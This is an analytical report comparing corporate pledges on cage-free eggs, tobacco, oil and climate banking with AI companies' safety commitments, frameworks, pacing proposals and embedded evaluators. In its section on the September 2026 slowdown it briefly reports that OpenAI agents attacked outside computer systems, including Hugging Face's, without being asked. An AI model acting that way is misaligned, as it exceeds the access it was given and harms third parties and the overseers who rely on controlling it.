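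Advocates' counts of cage-free pledges differ. *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) gives a total of over 2,700 companies, over 1,400 of which had already gone cage-free, while Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) gives over 3,400. The share of American hens living outside cages rose from about 13% to 45% in a decade, partly because ten states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of caged eggs. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* summarises a study of 44 countries over 13 years, in which each new pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens kept cage-free, after controlling for legislation.

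Companies had met 92% of the cage-free egg pledges due by 2024, according to *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025). But over 1,000 pledges, about 40% of the total, fell due in 2025. By February 2026 companies had met only 64% of all pledges due in 2025 or earlier, according to Faunalytics. That figure includes the older pledges, so the rate for those due in 2025 must have been lower, at about 35% if equal numbers fell due before 2025 and during it.

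The companies that set early deadlines were probably those that found the change easiest. The shared deadline may also have overstretched the campaigners. If they can run ten campaigns a year and ten companies break their pledges, each company can expect a campaign. If 200 companies break their pledges, each faces a one in 20 chance. A campaign would then have to do 120 points of harm, instead of 6, to deter a company that saves 6 points by breaking its pledge. Schiønning, who co-founded the campaign group Anima International, writes that hundreds of companies are late and seem to think they can avoid a campaign or wait one out.

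Campaigners with limited capacity can do better by announcing whom they will target next. The first company in line then faces a near-certain campaign, and once it gives in, another takes its place. American groups did something like this when they concentrated first on the grocery group Ahold Delhaize and, after it settled, named Kroger and Target, which had also abandoned their 2025 pledges.

### What Ahold Delhaize agreed to

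Ahold Delhaize, which owns Food Lion and Stop & Shop, promised in 2016 to sell only cage-free eggs in the United States by 2025. In December 2024 it postponed the date to 2032. Animal welfare groups then campaigned against it for a year in cities from Chicago to São Paulo (McInnis, 2026, *Campaign ends as Ahold Delhaize agrees to improving standards for animals*). They stopped in March 2026, when the company formally committed to going cage-free. *The Humane League Marks Major Win As Ahold Delhaize Advances Cage-Free Sourcing* (Wagner, 2026) presents the agreement as a significant breakthrough.

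The agreed date was still 2032, which Ahold Delhaize USA had chosen before the campaign began. The campaign's main gains were annual progress reports and the interim targets for 2026 and 2028 that the company announced in *Advancing Animal Welfare* (2026).

| Year | Cage-free share of eggs sold | Average rise needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | 29% | |
| 2026 | 35% | 6 points |
| 2028 | 56% | 10.5 points |
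| 2030 | 70% | 7 points |
| 2032 | 100% | 15 points |

The share rose by only 4 points in 2025, and the schedule leaves the steepest rise until last. A company that hoped campaigners would lose interest might choose the same schedule. But campaigners can now check progress on set dates and resume their campaign if necessary. Under the 2016 pledge, they had waited years for a progress report.

Campaigners can also check a company's excuses. Target blamed its lapse on the price of cage-free eggs. Bollard and Buckland found that the cheapest cage-free dozen at a Target in Chicago sold for $4.69 and the cheapest caged dozen for $2.99, although cage-free eggs cost producers only 19 cents more per dozen. In Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold a cage-free dozen for $2.99. Most of the price gap in Chicago was therefore Target's choice.

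Several multinationals have kept their cage-free egg promises only where campaigners and laws are strongest. *Asia Left Behind* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026), a release from Asian advocacy groups, reports that 99.2% of IHG's American hotels met the company's cage-free commitment in 2025, compared with none in Greater China. Unilever's latest figures show that it reached 100% in Europe and North America but only 7% in Asia and Oceania, and it has said it will end its global commitment. Cage-free eggs are harder to find in much of Asia, but Hilton reports that its managed hotels in the Philippines use only cage-free eggs.

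Some lapses end without a public campaign. Schiønning describes a large retailer that quietly narrowed a pledge his group had often praised. The group asked for a meeting six times, then sent the retailer a long document that listed all the praise and pointed out how the breach would look beside it. The earlier praise helped because the group could withdraw it, and after nine months and 42 emails the retailer restored the original pledge.

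A friendly group can also benefit from a hostile one. In the online experiment in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, companies offered more to a cooperative activist when a confrontational one threatened greater harm. But Schiønning warns that a company may talk only to the friendly group and use it as free protection against the others.

### Why tobacco companies are kept away from health policy

Tobacco control advocates concluded that they had no similar bargain to offer. Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty in force since 2005, requires governments to protect health policy from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". In 2008 the treaty's members unanimously adopted guidelines for applying the article. Their first principle is that the industry's interests and public health policy are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict".

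According to Tobacco Tactics' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, the convention's guidelines advise governments to reject partnerships and voluntary agreements with the tobacco industry and to give it no preferential treatment. Officials may still meet tobacco companies when regulating them requires it, but they should do so openly. The guidelines apply to officials at every level of government that could contribute to tobacco policy, and to anyone acting for them.

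Campaigners have shut out tobacco companies partly because their product harms people when used as intended, and partly because of the industry's record. In 1954 American cigarette companies published a statement in over 400 newspapers accepting responsibility for their customers' health and promising to fund independent research. In 2006 a federal judge found that they had deceived the public for decades, partly through the research bodies they funded. Fooks et al. (2017) cite studies of internal company documents showing how successfully the industry weakened, delayed and prevented health measures.

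Cigarette companies are excluded because they profit from smoking, and their record is evidence of how they act on that interest. The exclusion resembles grim trigger, in which one offence brings permanent punishment, but it would apply equally to a cigarette company founded yesterday, and a company can end it by leaving the tobacco business.

In 2017, Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The WHO refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same. In 2024 the foundation changed its name and said it no longer took tobacco money. Supporters of exclusion can argue that the WHO's refusal denied the company the credit it was paying for. Critics reply that Philip Morris now earns around two-fifths of its revenue from smoke-free products such as heated tobacco and nicotine pouches, and that smokers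 who switch to them probably benefit. The two positions are partly compatible, because a regulator can approve a less harmful product on the evidence without letting its maker help write the rules.

The evidence on whether exclusion reduces smoking is only indirect. The WHO estimates that the share of adults who use tobacco fell from about 26% in 2010 to about 20% in 2024. But a 2019 BMJ study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that the rate of decline in global cigarette consumption did not change significantly after countries adopted the treaty in 2003. Consumption per adult fell in rich countries and rose in poorer ones. Both findings concern the whole treaty. The effect of Article 5.3 alone is harder to isolate because governments that keep the industry at a distance also tend to tax cigarettes heavily and restrict advertising.

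### Oil companies: shutting out or holding shares

Climate campaigners have borrowed the tobacco treaty's language. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *Bad COP to Good COP* that the fossil fuel industry has an "irreconcilable conflict of interest" with climate policy and should not shape it. The group also notes in *Imagining a COP Free from Fossil Fuel Industry Influence* that the 250 largest oil and gas companies own only about 1.42% of the world's renewable energy capacity.

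Governments have not followed the tobacco precedent in the climate talks. The UN climate process has no formal conflict-of-interest policy, according to Transparency International. In *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026), the campaign coalition Kick Big Polluters Out counted delegations from 103 companies and industry groups with records of obstructing climate policy, 60 of them from the fossil fuel industry, at the November 2026 summit in Turkey. Thirty-one of the delegates sat on countries' official negotiating teams. Anderson's *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations* (2026) reports a separate count that found 50 fossil fuel representatives in Italy's delegation, up from 12 the year before.

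Nobody has tried excluding oil companies from the climate talks, so the results are unknown. Exclusion would probably achieve less there than in tobacco control, because many of the governments taking part own oil companies or depend on taxes from them. The president of the 2023 summit, for example, ran Abu Dhabi's state oil company.

Some investors shut out oil companies by selling their shares, hoping to stigmatise the industry and make it harder for companies to raise money. But other investors buy the shares, and Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculate in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that the effect on a company's cost of capital is too small to change its investment decisions. Sellers also give up their votes. Among those who kept their shares, the Church of England Pensions Board helped to lead investors' talks with Shell, which agreed in 2018 to set short-term carbon targets.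 In 2021 a small fund called Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board.

The pledges did not last. In 2020 BP said it would cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030. It reduced the target to 25% in 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised energy prices, and in February 2025 it dropped the target and planned to produce more. In June 2023 Shell abandoned a plan to let its oil output fall by 1–2% a year. The same month, the Church of England's investment funds, a leading advocate of engagement with the oil majors, announced that they would exclude them.

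Shareholders can also push a company to weaken its commitments. Shortly before BP dropped its target, the hedge fund Elliott had bought a stake of about 5% and was pressing for higher returns. Campaigners who had sold their shares could not vote against Elliott, though they would probably have lost.

### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the UN helped to launch in 2021, promised to cut the emissions linked to their loans and investments to net zero by 2050. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). American banks began to leave after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, and banks elsewhere followed. Some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke competition law, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

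In early 2025 the alliance tried to keep its members by dropping the requirement that they align their lending with the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Members still left, and on 3 October 2025 those who remained voted to close it. A sister group for asset managers, which had suspended its work when BlackRock left in January 2025, survived by no longer asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

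Easier terms failed to keep the banks in because the pressure to leave came from outside. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company suffers harm only for refusing a demand, but in practice the demand's opponents can also threaten companies that agree to it. If a bank loses 6 points by meeting a demand and opponents threaten to take another 4, an offer worth 9 is no longer enough. Climate campaigners could not match the threat of lawsuits and lost business in Republican states.

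Some banks kept their own targets after leaving climate alliances. In early 2025 Wells Fargo dropped its goals while the other five major American banks kept theirs, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure* (2025) reports that Singapore's three largest banks also kept theirs. Banks' lending matters more than their membership or targets. Kick Big Polluters Out calculates that 30 banks represented at the 2026 summit provided nearly $95 billion more to fossil fuel companies in 2025 than in 2023. That is a large rise for a group that averaged about $440 billion a year between 2021 and 2025, though the total does not separate banks that kept their targets from those that dropped them.

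Engagement won pledges that companies later abandoned. Those who favoured exclusion were right to distrust the pledges, but divestment did not stop BP from planning to pump more oil.

### Why the offer to stop worked better for eggs

A grocer can give up caged eggs and keep its main business. The change adds 19 cents to the cost of producing a dozen, and a campaign can easily threaten a larger loss than that. A cigarette company would have to give up cigarettes, so no realistic threat is large enough, and any smaller demand leaves most of the harm in place. Oil companies fall in between. They could move into other kinds of energy, but they would lose more by doing so when oil prices are high, so a pledge they can bear one year may be unbearable three years later.

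Compliance is also easier to check for eggs. Campaigners only need to know whether the hens were in cages, which they can find out from company reports, suppliers or outside audits. The same groups have had far less success with the Better Chicken Commitment, which sets five requirements for chickens raised for meat, including more space and slower-growing breeds. Companies had met 6% of these pledges due by 2025, and 76% of the companies had published nothing about their progress. Faunalytics puts the extra production cost at 6% to 22%, compared with at least 8% to 19% for cage-free eggs, so cost alone doesn't explain the difference. The newer campaign has had less time and attention, but having five requirements also gives companies more ways to fall short unnoticed.

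A promise of net zero by 2050 is harder still to check, because nobody can show that a company has broken it until 2050, when most of the people who made it will have retired. BP's 2030 target was easier to check, since everyone could see when the company weakened it. An AI company's promise to run a particular test before each release resembles the egg pledge, while a promise to develop the technology responsibly is closer to net zero.

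Finally, campaigners could act again if an egg pledge failed. Ahold Delhaize's lapse delayed the change by years, but they could resume their campaign, so the loss from trusting the company once was limited. A government that lets a cigarette company help draft a law may have to live with the result for decades. For the same reason, campaigners who have forgiven an egg producer and praise it for getting rid of its cages might still object to letting it write the welfare rules for everyone else.

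## How have AI companies' late, partial and withdrawn commitments been received?

Some of AI companies' promises resemble the egg pledges, because anyone can check on a given day whether the company has kept them, while others are closer to a bank's promise of net zero by 2050. Companies have joined safety commitments late, signed only parts of them and loosened what they signed. In September 2026 the heads of four leading labs went beyond these commitments and endorsed a slower pace of development.

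### Late frameworks after Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and four more, including the chipmaker Nvidia, joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Each company had to define in its framework the level of risk from a model that it would find intolerable, and it promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Because companies chose their own levels, outsiders could most easily check whether they had met the deadline.

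Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last week before the Paris summit, by which time xAI had only a draft. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with frameworks in its 2025 survey. That left eight of the 20 signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Samsung.

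The signatories had not appointed anyone to check the frameworks or agreed on any consequence for missing the deadline, so companies that missed it lost little. xAI probably drew more criticism for its late framework than Samsung did for having none. That is partly reasonable, since xAI was building one of the most capable models in the world. But xAI also publicly missed a later deadline it had set itself, while a company that says nothing more about its framework gives reporters no date to write about.

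### One chapter of the European code

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes the underlying duties on every company that sells such models in Europe. Companies can show they meet those duties by following the code.

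OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all three chapters of the code. xAI signed only the one on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions over-reach. Meta signed none of them, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the Act required.

xAI's partial commitment is an odd one, because the part it accepted is the part that deals with catastrophic risks. A responder who cares only about those has no reason to mark xAI down for the other two chapters. Someone who cares about authors' rights does, and would be wrong to read the signature as a sign of general good behaviour.

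The Commission told companies that did not fully sign the code to prove by other means that they met the duties it would have covered, and to expect more requests for information. It said that for a year from 2 August 2025 it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out everything in the code as acting in good faith. The Act gave the Commission the power, from 2 August 2026, to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature therefore no longer matter much in law, because both companies owe the same duties as Google, though they have a harder time proving that they meet them.

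### Commitments that their makers loosened

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to do this alone. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and it adds regular public reports on risk.

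Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world would be no safer. Critics answered that the old promise had been made for exactly that situation, since nobody needs a promise to pause when rivals are pausing too. Both arguments seem partly right. A lone pause may achieve little directly, but for more than two years people had relied on the promise when they judged the company, took jobs there or argued that the industry could govern itself.

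By contrast, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 explicitly lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

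The clause is a form of reciprocity, but it would mainly hurt the public, whereas tit for tat hurts the defector. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards because a rival had lowered its own, the rival might lose some customers, but the public would bear the added risk from both companies. The last condition limits the damage. If every lab had such a clause and kept its safeguards slightly stronger than the worst offender's, two careful labs could not drive each other's safeguards down, but one careless lab could still lead all the others to lower theirs to just above its own level.

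Companies and their critics sometimes disagree about whether there was a lapse. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual model card, a document describing tests and risks. It published a short card some weeks later. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping its promises, and it had labelled the March version experimental. The charge depended on whether a model counts as released once the public can use it, which the Seoul text did not settle.

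### Four labs endorse a slower pace

By September 2026, AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. Constantin (2026) reported on 6 September, in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for an industry slowdown. Shortly afterwards an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the danger.

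Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the sequence on Saturday 12 September.

1. At 10 a.m. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models.
2. An hour later Elon Musk, whose xAI had become SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Musk had signed an open letter in 2023 that called for a pause, but had not joined industry-wide calls for a slowdown.
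3. At 12:30 p.m. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.
4. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said that the direction was right and the details needed working through.

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis were late adopters in some sense, since none of them had signed the 2023 letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he rejected the idea then because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He compares studying the models of 2023 to learn how to control later ones to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, he argues, are capable enough to teach researchers what goes wrong. A cautious company that joined late would explain itself this way. Observers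 can partly test the explanation, because it implies that the company will spend the time it gains on safety research.

Political pressure could also explain the statements. Legislators were asking to stay in session to act on AI, with midterm elections 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that endorsing restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The events of that Saturday don't show which explanation is right, because the same four statements would be expected under either one.

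The four executives also differed widely in how much they committed to. Under Amodei's three-step plan, each lab would first give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and Anthropic committed to this at once without waiting for the others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Musk, in his three words, did not commit SpaceXAI to any of these steps, and Hassabis endorsed a general direction. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow suit, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

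### From the accord to a delayed training run

The next commitment was the White House accord of 29 September, which Meta signed alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact. It covers audits, internal controls and, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), board oversight. It contains nothing definite about pace. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu reads this as a declaration of mission accomplished. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking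 outside systems.

The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took OpenAI's staff through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed. It predicts that the company will find it hard to pace its technology, and harder still to get every leading developer to agree on a method.

More definite proposals came on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a law on the most advanced models. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also face a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and the government could block dangerous training or releases. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin,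 2026) explains that, under this proposal, labs would have to show that their safeguards worked before each increase in capability. Hassabis backed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

Anthropic also announced two steps of its own. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that the company had made its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier, and that Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay.

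Within a day, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the course of AI development, estimated how much these steps are worth. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the estimates as medians of wide ranges.

| Step | Status | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start pretraining six weeks later, while other research continues | Announced as done by Anthropic | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
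| Wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Adopted by Anthropic as an experiment | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait 60–90 days, for every company and every improvement | Proposed as law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |

The step that made the headlines has the least effect. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland finds that it gains only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this. Amodei's figure measures what Anthropic risks, which is almost half its lead if it leads by three months. Lifland's measures what everyone else gains, which is little because the researchers keep working in the meantime.

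The first figure matters more for judging sincerity, because the strength of a costly signal depends on what the sender gives up. But work that continues during the delay also reduces Anthropic's loss, so the signal is weaker than six weeks of lost lead would suggest. In a reply to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley pointed to other costly steps, including the transfer of a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work. That transfer is harder to undo in January than a change to the training schedule.

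In November, Anthropic therefore acted more in line with the promise it had dropped in February than with the policy that replaced it. It delayed a model because its security and alignment work had not reached the standard it wanted, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It did not promise to act this way again, although Amodei said it would postpone the training further if necessary.

There had been no clear reversal by early December, but little had come of the other statements either. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after the first essay, while the models grew more powerful. They also relay reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

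### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators were the one part of the September plan that a company could start alone, and companies acted on it faster than they had on the Seoul frameworks. Anthropic said on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. ABC News reports that such teams would have offices, badges and company laptops. They are supposed to watch training as well as finished models, check whether the company keeps its own safety rules, and report incidents. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors.

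On 5 November, less than eight weeks after the essay, METR published its first high-access report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

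This may well be a good reason, since telling rivals how to speed up their research would work against an effort to slow down. But a company that wanted to hide a weakness could remove the same passages and give the same reason, and readers could not tell the difference. As a partial remedy, METR is allowed to say when Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, and its report has a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what they cannot see, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

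Trust in outside evaluators is scarce. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that sceptics in the industry see so many financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic that competitors would never accept METR as a referee. Many safety research groups employ former lab staff or use the labs' models for free. Anthropic says that evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but shared friends and funders are harder to rule out.

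Suppose evaluators inside a lab notice 90% of breaches, but a sceptic thinks there is a one in three chance that they would play down any breach they noticed. The sceptic would then expect only 60% of breaches to reach the public. An evaluator with less access but no ties to the lab, who noticed 70% of breaches and reported them all, would convince that sceptic more. This is an argument for several evaluators with different backers. Olson found people with connections in Washington who were thinking of setting up firms for this purpose.

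### Building on the step, or leaving

Among people who worry about catastrophic risk, the disagreement is less about whether Anthropic's steps are good than about what to do next.

Lifland's response is the clearest case of accepting a step and asking for more. Lifland commends Amodei for publishing and supports risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a government power to block models, but objects to the core of Amodei's plan. Amodei opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Lifland wants to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland thinks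 making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

The forecasters said they valued the waiting period most and specified how much a longer one would help. Anthropic therefore knows it could gain more of their approval by lengthening it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the labs closely, is harsher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act, so outsiders can't easily tell which is happening. Mowshowitz's deeper objection is to the strategy that Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and others copy them to keep up. Mowshowitz argues that a company has to race to superintelligence to lead, which makes the others race too, and that better practices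 don't justify this if the "top" is still far too low.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further on 8 October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded staff to quit. Amodei's account of Anthropic's recruiting shows why this might hurt the companies. He says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of them because of some responsible practice, and that he asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down what that practice was. Once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in it. If recruiting can raise standards in this way, resignations and refusals should be able to as well, and they would deprive the labs of people who are hard to replace.

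The case against leaving is that those who go lose their influence and their view of what happens inside, and the people who stay will on average care less about safety. The researcher whose resignation preceded the September essays had a warning to give only because of having worked there. Leaving also works best as a threat from people who would stay if the company changed. Someone who would leave whatever it did gives it nothing to respond to. (Mowshowitz raises a smaller problem with the hiring channel. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, and its rivals may then copy a practice that matters less to recruits than it seems to.)

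Some advocates put less weight on the companies' conduct. In May 2026 the White House was considering a working group that could oversee testing before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called this a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate", in a statement published by Hardin (2026) in *White House working group on AI*. For someone who holds that view, a good voluntary step is welcome but changes little, because it doesn't provide a rule that would still hold if the company changed its mind.

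### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, thinks Amodei's plan is an obvious case of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. Risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", Sacks wrote in a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen. A large lab spreads them over a single family of models, but a business that adapts many small models for its own use would bear them repeatedly.

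If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a lab that earns $50 billion and half of revenue for a startup that earns $20 million. The argument therefore works against rules that apply to everyone, but it is much weaker against rules that apply only to developers of the most capable models, which is how Amodei frames the proposal. Safety advocates reply that small models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Advocates who make this point cannot consistently rely on an exemption for small developers.

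A second version of the charge is that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could freeze their lead, which Olson reports Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have pointed out several times. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere, and that the proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. Baker's view is more useful than the accusation because it separates motive from effect. A sincere company can still propose a rule that entrenches its own position, and legislators have to judge the rule whether or not the company is sincere.

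People outside the administration have voiced similar suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the design of regulation to Anthropic and OpenAI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writing in a conservative magazine, found that Amodei's proposals had been received coldly outside Anthropic.

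On the night of 12 September, Sacks had challenged the labs to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, everyone would know that their appeal had been a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. This is a good test of sincerity, because a company that wants rules only to burden its rivals gains nothing by slowing itself. Anthropic partly passed it with its training delay and waiting period, which bind nobody else, but these delayed what matters by only two or three days.

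Sacks still called the November plan regulatory capture. That isn't contradictory, since a bill can be bad for startups whatever its author's motives. But a critic who proposes a test should report the result. If he repeats the same charge after a company has done some of what he asked, the company learns that voluntary restraint won't improve its standing with him. By contrast, Sacks gave the companies full credit for the September accord, which required much less of them.

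### Should a broken promise score worse than silence?

Several groups grade AI companies, and the grades depend heavily on what each group counts. One approach is to list broken promises. Its critics call this a wall of shame and object that only companies that have made promises can appear on it. For example, Meta and xAI could not have broken a promise to follow the European copyright chapter, because neither made one.

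Silence needs a reputational penalty, but a smaller one than breaking a promise. Suppose a company gains 2 points of reputation for keeping a promise and loses 8 for breaking it, and that it sees a chance *q* of breaking it, perhaps because it cannot foresee what its rivals will do. Leaving aside what the company spends to keep the promise, making it is worth 2(1 − *q*) − 8*q*, or 2 − 10*q*, points on average. If silence has no penalty, the company should promise only when *q* is at most 20%. If silence loses it 3 points, it should promise when *q* is up to 50%. If silence loses it 8 points, as much as a broken promise, it should promise anything, including things it is certain not to do.

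In 2025 Jennifer Wang and three colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored 16 companies on the eight commitments from 2023. The average was 53%, and OpenAI did best with 83%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper did not score xAI, which had not signed.

The Future of Life Institute's index is harsher on companies that have made no commitments. Its expert panel grades companies on the same questions whether or not they have promised anything, and a company without a safety framework scores poorly on the questions about frameworks. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had published no comparable framework, were near the bottom. A company can't raise its grade by withdrawing a promise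 but, as with any score that relies on documents, it can do so by publishing a framework it doesn't follow, unless the panel finds out.

Scoring only promises or only conduct would miss part of Anthropic's record in 2026. A score based on promises would fall in February, when the company weakened its policy, but would not change for the November delay, which it had not promised. A score based on conduct would change little in February and rise in November. Predicting what Anthropic will do under pressure requires both scores, because the February change shows that it will revise a commitment it finds unworkable, and the November delay shows that it sometimes holds back when nothing obliges it to.

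It also matters whether a company announces a change before acting on it. Anthropic published its new policy, and OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. If trackers penalize an announced revision as heavily as a secret breach, companies have no reason to announce revisions, but if trackers don't penalize it at all, companies can drop any promise that becomes inconvenient. An intermediate penalty seems right, and trackers could reduce it for a company that explains the change and replaces the old promise with something outsiders can check.

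Scorers also need to record what a company actually said. Olson wrote that four labs had endorsed a potential pause, but in the essay they endorsed, Amodei states that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. A scorer who recorded "pause" in September would now accuse all four of breaking a promise they never made, and would miss the more reasonable question of whether the three labs other than Anthropic have slowed anything at all.

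### Laws that replace promises

Governments have begun to turn voluntary commitments into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Companies may still change their frameworks, but they must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The law therefore treats breaches and revisions differently, a distinction that trackers struggle to make. It also applies to large developers that never made voluntary commitments. However, each company still writes its own framework, so the law can't ensure that the framework is strong.

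The European Union makes access to its market conditional on meeting its requirements. The Commission can fine providers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses the code keeps its access as long as it complies some other way, so the condition does not punish the refusal itself.

The American federal government has done less. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act on the executives' appeal in September. According to Open Magazine, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told Axios that there was "no path forward without regulation".

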